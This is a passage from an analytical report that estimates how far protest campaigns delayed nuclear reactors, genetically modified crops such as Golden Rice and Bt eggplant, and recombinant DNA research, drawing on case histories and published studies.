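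Aldrich and Berndt assembled data on 228 communities where companies had tried to site a reactor, whether or not anyone there had protested, which avoids the usual bias toward famous fights. They tested which features of a county, its regulations and the proposed reactor were associated with completion or cancellation. *Nuclear plant siting* (2014), a blog post, reproduces the abstract of an earlier draft with more than 210 cases. In that draft, regulation, collective action and the features of the reactor predicted the outcome best. So people power and regulation, which their title presents as alternatives, may both have mattered. But they studied whether a company finished a plant, so their results can't be converted into months of delay.

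### Costs and delays in other countries

Nuclear construction costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell steadily. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares overnight costs for 349 reactors, 58 percent of all those ever built, in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. If nuclear power inevitably became more expensive as builders gained experience, costs should have risen everywhere, including in countries where protesters had little influence. The paper concludes that the technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

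Koomey and colleagues objected that overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large part of the price of a plant that takes ten years to build. They also distrusted the French figures, which excluded €10 billion of engineering, labor and other costs, and the South Korean figures, which came from the national utility without an independent audit. Even on these figures, they wrote, costs had risen since the 1970s in almost every country except South Korea. They also complained that nobody could check the data, but the Breakthrough Institute, the research group where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, has since offered them for download.

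The criticism weakens the claim that rising costs are avoidable. It weakens the finding that the United States was an outlier much less, because including interest on its slow projects would make American costs even higher. The reason the United States was an outlier is less clear. Opponents had more opportunities to block plants there, but dozens of utilities were also building different designs, while in South Korea a single utility designed, built and ran every plant.

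Kitschelt's comparison of four countries has the same problem, though it measures delay directly. French protesters had few ways to influence policy, so France's average delay of 16 months roughly shows how late reactors ran when opposition was ineffective. Subtracting that delay from the other countries' averages leaves 70 months for the United States, 40 for West Germany and 10 for Sweden.

The campaigns' effect was probably smaller than these remainders. The French state utility built standard designs with government backing, while American utilities had to raise money from investors and then cope with Three Mile Island. Some American owners may also have welcomed a delay once demand weakened. Against that, French protesters may have caused a few of the 16 months, and an average delay leaves out plants that opponents stopped completely. In 1981, for example, France's new president, François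 Mitterrand, canceled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany after years of local resistance.

### Three plants that opponents stopped

The campaign's role is clearest where a company was ready to build or run a plant and a specific decision prevented it. In February 1975, just after work began on a reactor at Wyhl in southwestern Germany, local farmers and winegrowers occupied the site. Police removed them within days, but about 28,000 people came back and retook it, and protesters stayed for roughly eight months. In 1977 a court blocked the plant over inadequate protection against a burst reactor vessel, and a higher court overturned that ruling only in 1982. By then the region no longer needed the power, and in 1983 the state premier said it could do without the plant until the 1990s. Opponents had delayed the plant long enough for the need for it to disappear, so protest and weak demand both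 help explain why the utility never built it.

Demand explains less of what happened in Austria. Builders had finished the country's first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf, when opposition led the government to hold a referendum in November 1978. Voters rejected the plant by 50.5 percent to 49.5 percent, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, before the Three Mile Island accident. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if the plant lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor. Even so, the campaign needed to persuade only about one voter in 200 to change the result. Without the campaign, Austria would probably not have held the vote, and the plant could have opened in about 1979.

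On Long Island, New York, opponents kept a finished nuclear plant closed without a national vote. More than 15,000 people rallied against the Shoreham reactor, according to the Good Energy Collective's *State of Play Siting of Nuclear Projects*. After Three Mile Island, federal rules required a workable evacuation plan. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that no safe evacuation was possible and refused to help write a plan, and the state's governor supported the county. The NRC granted a full license in 1989, but by then the utility had agreed to give up the plant in return for financial help. Shoreham had cost more than $5 billion and never supplied power commercially.

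The opponents won at Shoreham, but much of the plant's overrun came from design changes and poor productivity. The Good Energy Collective also names Surry 3 and 4 in Virginia and Marble Hill 1 and 2 in Indiana as projects that developers abandoned partly because of community opposition. Those cancellations are harder to attribute to opposition because the companies also faced high costs and uncertain demand.

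### What Chernobyl changed

Three Mile Island allowed local governments to use evacuation as a legal argument against nuclear plants. After the much worse accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, opponents of nuclear power found a new audience across Europe. *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) used weather-driven differences in radioactive fallout across Swedish municipalities as a natural experiment. Voters in municipalities with more fallout were more likely to support the anti-nuclear Green Party, even after allowing for earlier views on nuclear power. The Swedish Greens entered parliament in 1988. In Italy, voters backed three referendum measures against nuclear power in 1987, and the last reactors closed in 1990.

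*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compares reactor building before and after Chernobyl in 34 countries. In the 15 that were democracies in 1985, growth in the number of operating reactors slowed after the accident by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors per country per year, depending on the statistical model. In the other 19, the estimates ranged from almost no change to a slowdown of 0.3. This fits the idea that accidents do more damage to a technology where the public can influence the government.

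But the timing makes it less certain that Chernobyl caused the slowdown. Reactors take many years to build, so the number that opened in the late 1980s depended largely on decisions from the 1970s. The United States had 90 of the 294 reactors in those democracies in 1985, and according to the Breakthrough Institute, no American plant started construction between Three Mile Island and 2009. American growth would therefore have ended soon even without Chernobyl. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier abstract (Qian 2023), partly addresses this doubt. It attributes the slowdown in democracies to longer delays at plants already under construction, which an accident could cause immediately. However, the price of oil also collapsed in 1986, and a simple comparison of the years before and after can't separate the effects of the two events.

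Makarin and colleagues also studied who used the Chernobyl accident to oppose nuclear power. In Congress, donations from fossil fuel companies were associated with fewer pro-nuclear votes only after Chernobyl, and mostly on closely contested bills. American newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became more likely to speak against nuclear power. The miners were defending their jobs, like the workers in other campaigns against technology, but the fossil fuel companies were insiders with a rival product to sell. These companies may have caused some of the delay that people attribute to protesters.

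### How long the restrictions lasted

Governments rarely carried out a nuclear phase-out on the original schedule. Most of the decisions below followed both a campaign and an accident.

| Country | Restriction | What happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Ban on nuclear power, 1978 | Still in force, and part of the constitution since 1999 |
| Sweden | Decision in 1980 to close all reactors by 2010 | Government closed two early, in 1999 and 2005; parliament allowed replacements in 2010 and lifted the limit on their number in 2023 |
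| Italy | Referendums in 1987; last reactors closed in 1990 | Voters rejected a revival in 2011; the cabinet approved a bill to allow new reactors in 2025 |
| Germany | Phase-out law, 2002 | Parliament extended reactor lifetimes in 2010 and reversed itself in 2011; the last reactors closed in 2023 |
| Belgium | Law of 2003 to close all reactors by 2025 | Government kept two reactors until 2035; parliament repealed the phase-out in 2025 |

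France also abandoned a 2015 legal target to cut nuclear power to half of the country's electricity by 2025. Parliament postponed the deadline to 2035 and then dropped the target in 2023. In California, a utility agreed in 2016 to close its Diablo Canyon plant by 2025, but a 2022 state law postponed the closure to 2030. Fear of power shortages and concern about climate change had made existing reactors more attractive. They were also cheap to keep, since their owners had already paid for them.

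Lifting a restriction did not bring new reactors quickly. Sweden has allowed them since 2010, but none had opened by 2026. Between 2015 and 2020, the owners of four Swedish reactors closed them early, blaming low electricity prices and a special tax. This suggests that for much of the period since 1980, a Swedish utility would not have built another reactor even with permission. The 30 years between the phase-out decision and its reversal therefore overstate the delay the campaign caused. Even in the United States, which never had a national ban, no commercial reactor had received a federal construction permit for nearly ten years before one in Kemmerer, Wyoming, did in 2026.

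Germany lost more, because its reactors were already running. The 2010 extension would have given them about 12 more years on average, but the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan led the government to abandon it. Harrison estimates that protests raised the probability of Germany's exit by 10 to 30 percentage points, which implies an expected loss of 1.2 to 3.6 years per reactor. This figure is very rough, because Harrison was guessing at the probability and later governments might have repealed the 2010 law anyway.

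### How much delay campaigns caused

Individual cases are the best starting point for estimating delays to American plants. Objections over environmental review, accidents and evacuation added about 6 to 25 months to the construction permits in which opponents raised them. State intervention could add about four months to an operating license, for a total of 10 to 29 months. Industry-wide suspensions and redesigns could add several more. The total should be lower if regulators would have spent some of this time anyway. A range of one to three years is reasonable, well below the 70-month gap between the American and French averages.

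| Country | Delay attributable to campaigns | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 to 3 years per contested plant that opened | Moderate: case records, but uncertain attribution |
| West Germany | 1 to 3 years per reactor that opened, plus 1 to 4 years of expected lost operation from the later phase-out | Weak: mostly a comparison with France and a guess about the exit |
| Sweden | 0 to 1 year per reactor that opened, plus two early closures | Weak for new reactors, stronger for the closures |
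| France | 0 to 1 year per reactor that opened | Weak: no similar country without protests |
| Austria | At least 47 years for the first plant | Strong: a finished plant and a very close vote |
| Italy | Up to 36 years without nuclear power | Weak: Chernobyl and the campaign acted together |

The ranges for individual reactors leave out plants that companies canceled or never proposed. Opponents caused some of these losses, as at Wyhl and Shoreham, but no study reliably estimates what share. If opponents caused even a tenth of the American cancellations, the national delay would be longer than the table suggests.

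The effect of Western campaigns on how fast reactors improved is even less certain. They may have slowed improvement, but there is no good estimate of how much, and the effect could plausibly be zero. AI Impacts argues that costs fell at first, until regulation and opposition reversed the trend from about 1970 by leaving builders fewer plants to learn from. But Eash-Gates and colleagues found that American costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, so extra American plants might not have made the next ones cheaper. Construction also continued elsewhere. Using figures from 2019, Makarin and colleagues counted 51 reactors under construction worldwide, only five of them in the United States or Western and Central Europe. Recent Chinese plants had taken four to six years to build.

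## Whether bans on genetically modified crops slowed the rest of the world

Genetically modified (GM) crops, whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory, are a better test than reactors of whether a delay in one region spreads to others. Reactors are few and slow to build, while farmers choose what to plant every year and analysts count the result. Large-scale planting of GM crops began in 1996, mostly in North America. Two years later the European Union (EU), one of the world's largest food importers, stopped approving new ones. The campaign behind that halt has kept GM crops off nearly all European farms ever since. It had little lasting effect on the planting of GM soybeans, maize and cotton in the Americas, but it probably delayed GM wheat everywhere, and it influenced governments whose farmers sold to Europe.

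### How the European campaign worked

After years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted in March 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. The first shiploads of American GM soybeans reached Europe later that year, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Mad cow disease and Dolly probably both made people less willing to trust officials and scientists, though neither had anything to do with GM food. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 33 to 51 percent in Britain and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece.

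Environmental groups used this mood to press supermarkets to drop GM ingredients, and the supermarkets had little reason to resist, since the ingredients saved their customers almost nothing. The British frozen-food chain Iceland removed them from its own products in March 1998, and the other major British chains had followed by the spring of 1999. Activists also destroyed crops. In June 1999 the French farmers' leader José Bové helped wreck GM rice plants at a research center in Montpellier, and the next month Greenpeace members cut down GM maize in Norfolk, England. A jury later acquitted the Greenpeace members of criminal damage. Applications to run GM field trials in the EU fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001, though the halt in approvals also gave companies less reason to run trials.

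That halt depended on a few governments, some of which included Green parties. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing GM food. An approval needed 62 of the 15 member governments' 87 votes, so 26 votes could block it, and these five had 30. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could legally approve a crop when governments deadlocked, but it did not until May 2004. The halt lasted nearly six years. Harrison guesses that protests raised the probability of the halt by 30 to 50 percentage points, which implies an expected delay of two to three years in approvals. The effect on farming lasted much longer.

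The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the EU in 2003. Three years later a WTO panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed its reviews of 24 of 27 products, and that six member states had banned approved crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe. The EU began approving more GM crops for import, but European farmers planted hardly any more than before. France grew about 22,000 hectares of insect-resistant maize in 2007 and banned it the next year.

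In 2015 the EU allowed each government to ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy. Seventeen countries and four regions in two others did so within months. Some research had already left Europe. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, blaming a lack of acceptance in Europe.

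Spain gives some idea of what its neighbors would have planted without bans. It never banned the insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, and Spanish farmers have planted it on roughly a third of their maize land, mainly where the insects are a severe problem. Northern Europe has fewer of these insects, so adoption there might have stayed low even without a campaign.

Gene editing reopened the dispute, because it can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the GM rules, in a case brought by the farmers' union that Bové had helped found. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a law that divides these plants into two categories and keeps one under the GM rules, according to its *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Europe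 Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that the other category, for plants that conventional breeding could have produced, will face the same rules as ordinary crops. Parliament insisted on excluding from this second category plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, the two main traits in the fights of the 1990s.

The EU law will apply from about mid-2028. American companies were selling oil from gene-edited soybeans in 2019, so the EU will be about nine years behind, although few gene-edited foods were ready for sale at first.

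### What the rest of the world planted

Europe's refusal of GM crops does not seem to have seriously slowed the leading producers. The world's GM crop area almost tripled from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004, while the EU approved nothing. It reached a record 216 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. In 2018 the EU grew only about 0.1 million hectares, while the United States grew more than 70 million.

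The share of American maize with insect-resistance genes fell from 26 percent in 1999 to 19 percent in 2000, and didn't pass its earlier peak until 2003. Worry about exports may have contributed, but farmers also expected fewer pests. Even if the campaign caused the whole setback, it delayed adoption by at most about four years.

The totals also don't show how narrow adoption has been. GM crops cover only 4.2 percent of the world's farmland, according to *Global GMO acreage remains stagnant* by Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GM crops. Four countries have 85 percent of the GM area, and four crops (soybeans, maize, cotton and canola, an oilseed) make up 99 percent of it.

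Some countries have also stopped growing GM crops. ISAAA's *Global Status of Commercialized Biotech/GM Crops* (2026), from an organization that promotes these crops, counts 44 countries that have grown them since 1996 and 29 that have only imported them. Only 31 were growing them in 2024, so about 13 had stopped. Campaigns don't explain all of these cases. Burkina Faso, for example, abandoned GM cotton in 2016 because its fibers were too short for buyers.

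### How European buyers influenced farmers abroad

European rules did more to stop farmers growing GM crops than to stop companies selling them. The EU still imports roughly 30 million tons of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly GM, as animal feed. Shops do not have to label meat or milk from animals that ate GM feed, so consumers who might have refused it rarely know. *Removing politics from innovations that improve food security* argues that countries with cultivation bans end up paying foreign farmers to grow GM crops for them. In this case, cultivation moved abroad and worldwide use of GM crops hardly changed.

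Canada lost a European market for canola seed, but the loss did little harm. *Comparing the Adoption of Genetically Modified Canola in Canada and Australia* (Biden, 2016) reports that EU imports of Canadian canola seed fell almost to zero after Canadian farmers began growing GM varieties commercially in 1997. Britain's Soil Association, which promotes organic farming, estimated the loss at C$300 million to C$400 million by 2002. But exporters sold the seed to other countries, and Europe still bought canola oil, in which tests could not detect GM material. Canadian canola fetched about the same price as Australian canola, which was GM-free until 2008.

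Exporters could not redirect wheat so easily. Monsanto, an American seed company, had applied in the United States and Canada for approval of a wheat that survived its Roundup weedkiller. Buyers in Europe and Japan said they would refuse it and might stop buying any wheat from a country that grew it. The Canadian Wheat Board, which sold most of Canada's wheat exports, opposed the crop, as did many American growers. Monsanto shelved it in May 2004.

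The first GM wheat sold commercially was a drought-tolerant type in Argentina. Regulators approved it in 2020 but allowed sales only after Brazil, Argentina's main customer, had agreed to import it. At least 16 years therefore passed between Monsanto's withdrawal and the first commercial GM wheat. This is the best candidate for a frontier delay in agriculture, but the campaign probably did not cause all of it. Monsanto said that the area planted with spring wheat had shrunk by nearly a quarter since 1997, which made the product less profitable. Drought tolerance is also harder to engineer than resistance to a weedkiller.

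Large buyers also ended an American GM potato. Monsanto began selling one that resisted beetles in 1995, but withdrew it in 2001 after McDonald's and other big customers told their suppliers not to use it. A new insecticide that controlled the same pest had gone on sale by then, so the potato might have struggled anyway.

In Africa, fear for exports is harder to separate from other motives. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American maize because some of it was GM. Its government cited health risks and the danger that farmers would plant the grain and lose customers in Europe. Kenya banned GM food imports in 2012, after a French study reported tumors in rats fed GM maize. The journal later retracted the study, but the ban lasted ten years. In *Starved for Science* (2008), the political scientist Robert Paarlberg blamed European aid agencies, campaign groups and importers for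 much of Africa's reluctance. But most African maize never goes to Europe, so the actual risk to trade was small. Many governments also lacked the laws and staff to review a GM crop.

*Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* estimates that one-year delays in approving GM cowpeas in Benin, Niger and Nigeria, maize in Kenya and cooking bananas in Uganda would together cost consumers about $77 million and farmers roughly half as much. A five-year delay to disease-resistant cassava would remove 23 percent of the expected benefit in Uganda and 38 percent in Tanzania, according to *Opportunities for Orphan Crops*. Neither work shows how much delay campaigners caused. In 2024 South Africa planted 3.5 million hectares of GM crops, and seven other African countries also grew them commercially, according to ISAAA (2026).

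### Canola in Australia

Australia offers a clearer comparison because its national regulator had already approved two types of weedkiller-tolerant GM canola in 2003. Grain companies and growers, especially in the wheat industry, then worried that they would lose export markets over traces of GM canola. The main canola-growing states imposed moratoriums, which national law allowed only for marketing reasons, not safety. European campaigners had thus influenced Australian farming indirectly, through the grain industry's fear of losing exports.

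GM cotton did not raise that fear and met little resistance from consumers. Australian farmers began growing it in 1996, under the same national government, and by 2012 it made up nearly all of the country's cotton crop.

The EU approved imports of both canola types in 2005 and 2007, which removed the main commercial argument for the bans. A review in Victoria found no price advantage in staying GM-free. Victoria and New South Wales allowed planting in 2008, and Western Australia followed in 2010. *Genetic Modification for Agriculture* reports that South Australia lifted its moratorium only in 2020. If farmers would otherwise have started in 2004, the bans delayed first planting by four years in Victoria and New South Wales, six in Western Australia and 16 in South Australia.

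Biden also estimated the effects of the delay. He assumed that Australian farmers would otherwise have started growing GM canola in 2004 and adopted it along an S-shaped curve modeled on Canada's, up to 80 percent of the crop. He took yields and costs per hectare from surveys of growers. On these assumptions, Australia lost about 1.1 million tons of canola between 2004 and 2014, and farmers sprayed an extra 6.5 million kilograms of weedkiller.

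The effect on farmers' income depends on which survey answers are used. The delay cost growers A$486 million if Biden's calculations from yields and weed control costs are used for their profit margins, but made them A$189 million better off if the margins they reported are used. Biden trusts the loss estimate more, because few growers reported their margins and one or two extreme answers could change a year's average. Stuart Smyth helped supervise the thesis and later published a version of the study with Biden and David Hudson. He used only the loss in the summary of a CSIRO talk, *The Economic and Environmental Cost of Australia’s GM Canola Moratorium*.

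Even the estimated loss is probably too high. In 2015 Australian farmers planted 444,000 hectares of GM canola, roughly a fifth of the crop, although the largest growing states had allowed it for at least five years. Farmers already had conventional varieties that tolerated other weedkillers, and GM seed carried high fees. For South Australia alone, the economist Kym Anderson estimated a cost of A$33 million from 2004 to 2018, less than half of Biden's A$76 million for a shorter period. The length of the delay is therefore much better established than its cost.

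### Eggplant in India and Bangladesh

India blocked a genetically modified eggplant that Bangladesh approved. The Indian seed company Mahyco gave the plant a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) so that it produces a protein that kills its worst insect pest. Indian regulators cleared it in October 2009, but Greenpeace, farmers' groups and several state governments objected. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, held public hearings in seven cities. In February 2010 he imposed a moratorium, citing public opposition and a lack of scientific agreement, and it was still in force in 2025.

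Bangladesh approved Bt eggplants, which carry Mahyco's gene, in 2013 and gave seedlings to 20 farmers in January 2014. By 2018 about 27,000 farmers, or 17 percent of the country's eggplant growers, were growing them. In a randomized trial there, Bt eggplant raised yields by 40 to 50 percent and cut spending on pesticides by more than a third.

If Indian farmers had started planting the crop in 2010 and adopted it as fast as farmers in Bangladesh did, at least a tenth of them would have been growing it by 2014. By 2025, India was therefore at least 15 years late in first planting the crop and at least 11 years late in reaching one-tenth adoption. This estimate assumes that Indian demand would have been similar, though the Bangladeshi government promoted the crop and distributed seed. Fewer than half of Bangladesh's growers had adopted it by 2018, so the comparison can't show when half of India's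 would have.

Farmers in India had grown Bt cotton legally since 2002, and it soon covered more than 90 percent of the country's cotton area. The moratorium on Bt eggplant therefore reflected a campaign against GM food rather than a general refusal of GM crops. It also did not stop farmers in neighboring Bangladesh from growing the same eggplant, even though its developer was Indian.

### Golden Rice

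The most bitter dispute concerns Golden Rice, which contains beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists made the first prototype of the rice in 1999 and expected commercial varieties by 2002. In 2021, Philippine regulators became the first to approve it for farming.

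Campaigners did not cause most of this 19-year gap directly. The first version of the rice contained only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and developers did not have a much richer one until 2005. They then chose one insertion of the new genes, called an event, and bred it into local varieties. That rice yielded less than ordinary rice in field trials in the Philippines, so the developers switched to another event in 2014.

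| Period | What held up the rice | Type of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2005 | Too little beta-carotene | Technical |
| 2005–2014 | Breeding and field tests of one event | Technical and regulatory |
| 2014–2017 | Poor yields, then a change of event | Mostly technical |
| 2017–2021 | Philippine safety reviews | Regulatory |

Of the 19 years, about six were mainly technical, nine were a mixture, and the four years of final review were mainly regulatory. Activists destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013, but the researchers had other plots and lost little time. The campaign caused more delay through its effect on regulation. If it caused between a quarter and all of the four years of final review, and between a tenth and half of the nine mixed years, it was responsible for roughly two to eight years in total. These shares are guesses, because regulators would have demanded some testing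 anyway.

Wesseler and Zilberman tried to put a monetary value on the power of the opposition to Golden Rice. They modeled why a government would delay the rice when its health benefits seem to exceed its costs. They concluded that officials must see an additional cost, such as a political one, and are waiting in the hope of learning whether it is real.

In a simplified version, the rice is worth *V*, the feared cost is *C*, and *q* is the chance that the fear proves false. Approving now is worth *V* − (1 − *q*)*C* on average. Waiting, and approving only if the fear proves false, is worth *qdV*, where *d* is a fraction that reduces the benefit because it comes later. The government prefers to wait if:

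C > V(1 − qd) / (1 − q)

If *q* is one-half and *d* is two-thirds, *C* must be more than a third larger than *V*. The model's estimate of the fear therefore comes from the benefits and the fact of the delay, and nobody measured what officials believed. For India, the full model gave a perceived cost of at least $199 million a year for about a decade, and a loss of 1.4 million years of healthy life.

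The estimate assumes that Golden Rice was ready in 2002. Critics such as the anthropologist Glenn Stone replied that it was still not ready more than a decade later, and that activists had not caused its problems in the field. If they are right, Indian farmers could have grown little or none of it in the decade the estimate covers, so most of the 1.4 million years would have been lost even without any opposition. Other critics argued that supplements, fortified food and better diets could fix the deficiency without GM rice.

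Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice* that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002, and that regulation slowed the breeding. Because regulators approve each event separately, testing several at once was very expensive, so the developers worked on them one after another. They also replied that the alternatives had not ended the deficiency in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa and would probably cost more. The first reply is partly convincing, since testing several events at once might have avoided the setback of 2014. But it does not show that the rice would have been ready 12 years earlier, or distinguish the rules that campaigners won from those that ordinary caution would have produced. The 1.4 million figure is best read as an upper estimate of the harm the campaign did in India during that decade.

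In the Philippines, opponents have held back GM crops mainly through the courts. In December 2015 the Supreme Court stopped field trials of Bt eggplant and struck down the national rules for approving GM crops, which also held up other applications. The government wrote new rules within months, and the court reversed its decision in July 2016. Regulators approved Golden Rice in 2021 and Bt eggplant in 2022, and farmers' groups and Greenpeace then petitioned the Supreme Court again. It accepted the case in 2023 and sent it to the Court of Appeals, which in April 2024 revoked the permits for both crops and ordered a halt to planting. The judges held that scientists disagreed about the risks, and that the government had to prove the crops safe and show it had followed the law. They did not find that either crop had harmed anyone.

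ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that after the ruling, Philippine regulators still approved a different variety of GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, in April 2026. The publication is an account of a workshop that ISAAA and an industry group held for the country's judges.

### Why some delays crossed borders and others did not

Grain from thousands of farms shares trucks, silos and ships, so farmers who never planted GM crops can still lose customers who reject traces of GM material. Biden cites estimates that keeping GM and ordinary canola separate in Australia would cost 5 to 9 percent of the price farmers receive, not counting the cost of testing. The EU allows food without a GM label to contain up to 0.9 percent of an approved GM variety by accident, but almost none of an unapproved one. A single import approval can therefore remove much of the risk for exporters,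 even if European shoppers still dislike the product.

| Crop | Main use | Delay outside Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans in the Americas | Animal feed and oil | Little or none |
| Insect-resistant maize in the United States | Animal feed | At most about 4 years |
| Canola in Canada | Oil and animal feed | Little or none |
| Canola in Australia | Oil and animal feed, but exporters also sold wheat | 4 to 16 years, depending on the state |
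| Wheat | Human food | At least 16 years, only partly due to campaigns |
| Eggplant in India | Human food | At least 15 years |
| Golden Rice in the Philippines | Human food | 2 to 8 years before approval, plus time lost to the 2024 ruling |

The long delays mostly involve food that people eat directly. Australian canola is the exception, because its growers worried about the wheat that shipped through the same ports. The campaign had less effect on animal feed, since European farmers needed soybeans and their customers could not see what the animals had eaten. Its reach was also limited because Canada's exporters could sell to large markets elsewhere.

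European buyers had little influence over GM eggplant grown for Indians or Golden Rice grown for Filipinos, so campaigners in those countries had to win over a minister or a court. International groups such as Greenpeace provided arguments and money, and the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty adopted in 2000, lets countries refuse GM imports when the evidence on safety is incomplete. Both helped campaigners in many countries, but each government still made its own decision, and Bangladesh planted the eggplant that India had refused.

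## Pauses in recombinant DNA, stem cell and solar geoengineering research

A campaign against research causes a lasting delay only if it stops the work at almost every laboratory that could do it, because scientists anywhere can read about an experiment that only one country permits. A national crop ban, by contrast, keeps the crop off that country's farms even if its neighbors grow it. Stopping research can be easier in a new field, which may have only a handful of laboratories and no industry to defend them.

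Biologists paused some genetic engineering for seven months in 1974 and 1975. A limit on US funding for embryonic stem cell research lasted seven and a half years, though American scientists had largely caught up before it ended. Opponents of solar geoengineering permanently stopped a Harvard experiment, but they probably did little to delay the technology.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz hoped to grow the combined DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to warn that the bacteria might escape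 and spread a cancer-causing gene. Berg postponed the experiment, but by late 1973 other scientists in California had gotten bacteria to copy frog genes.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. They asked only for caution with other animal DNA, according to Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions.

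The pause had lasted seven months, and Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* found no known violations. But Berg and his colleagues were holding back their own work as well as asking others to stop, so the pause is better evidence that a profession can restrain itself than that outsiders can force it to stop.

Scientists who needed specially weakened bacteria had to wait another year or more after the pause officially ended. In July 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funded most of the research, issued guidelines with four levels of containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, which required airtight cabinets with built-in gloves. Some experiments also required the weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies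 and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody had such bacteria at the time of Asilomar, and the first strain was not ready until 1976.

The guidelines did not satisfy everyone in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had a long-standing feud with the university, opposed the laboratory, as did some scientists, including the Harvard biologist George Wald. In July 1976 the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council later extended the moratorium by three months and then by 30 days. Meanwhile, a review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The board recommended allowing the research with a few extra precautions, and the council agreed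 in February 1977.

| Restriction | Period | Length | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | July 1974 to February 1975 | 7 months | Two kinds of experiment, worldwide |
| Cambridge moratorium | July 1976 to February 1977 | 7 months | P3 and P4 experiments in one city |
| Original NIH guidelines | July 1976 to December 1978 | 29 months | Precautions for federally funded work, and a ban on a few experiments |

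### Why the restrictions eased

Scientists could test for the danger they had feared, and the tests were reassuring. In June 1977 specialists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. In December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted others. By 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant clones without demonstrated harm, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

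Many scientists had also lost patience. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response," according to the history magazine Distillations. Congress considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, including proposals to extend the guidelines to private companies. Stanley Cohen of Stanford, a pioneer of the technique, and other scientists fought such legislation, and none of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

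Commercial interest had begun during the pause. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the work of Cohen and Herbert Boyer, both of whom had signed Berg's letter. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976 and competed with teams at Harvard and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to make human insulin in bacteria. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that the winner could expect contracts with drug companies and probably a Nobel Prize.

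The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for work with the natural human insulin gene, so Walter Gilbert of Harvard packed "a laboratory in a kit" and flew with his team to Porton Down, a government research center in England, he recalled in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*. At UCSF, researchers cloned the rat insulin gene in early 1977 with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones in March, repeated the work with a certified plasmid, and announced in May that they had cloned the gene, without mentioning the breach. Following the rules therefore delayed them by about two months.

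The guidelines were strict about natural animal DNA because it might contain hidden viruses, so Boyer's company, Genentech, paid chemists to build an insulin gene from scratch. In September 1978 its scientists used the artificial gene to make human insulin in bacteria. Yi argues that another team might have done this first if Asilomar had never happened. But nobody had cloned even the rat insulin gene before 1977, so the guidelines probably delayed bacterial insulin by a year at most, and perhaps not at all. The 1974 pause could have added a few months.

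### The limit on stem cell funding

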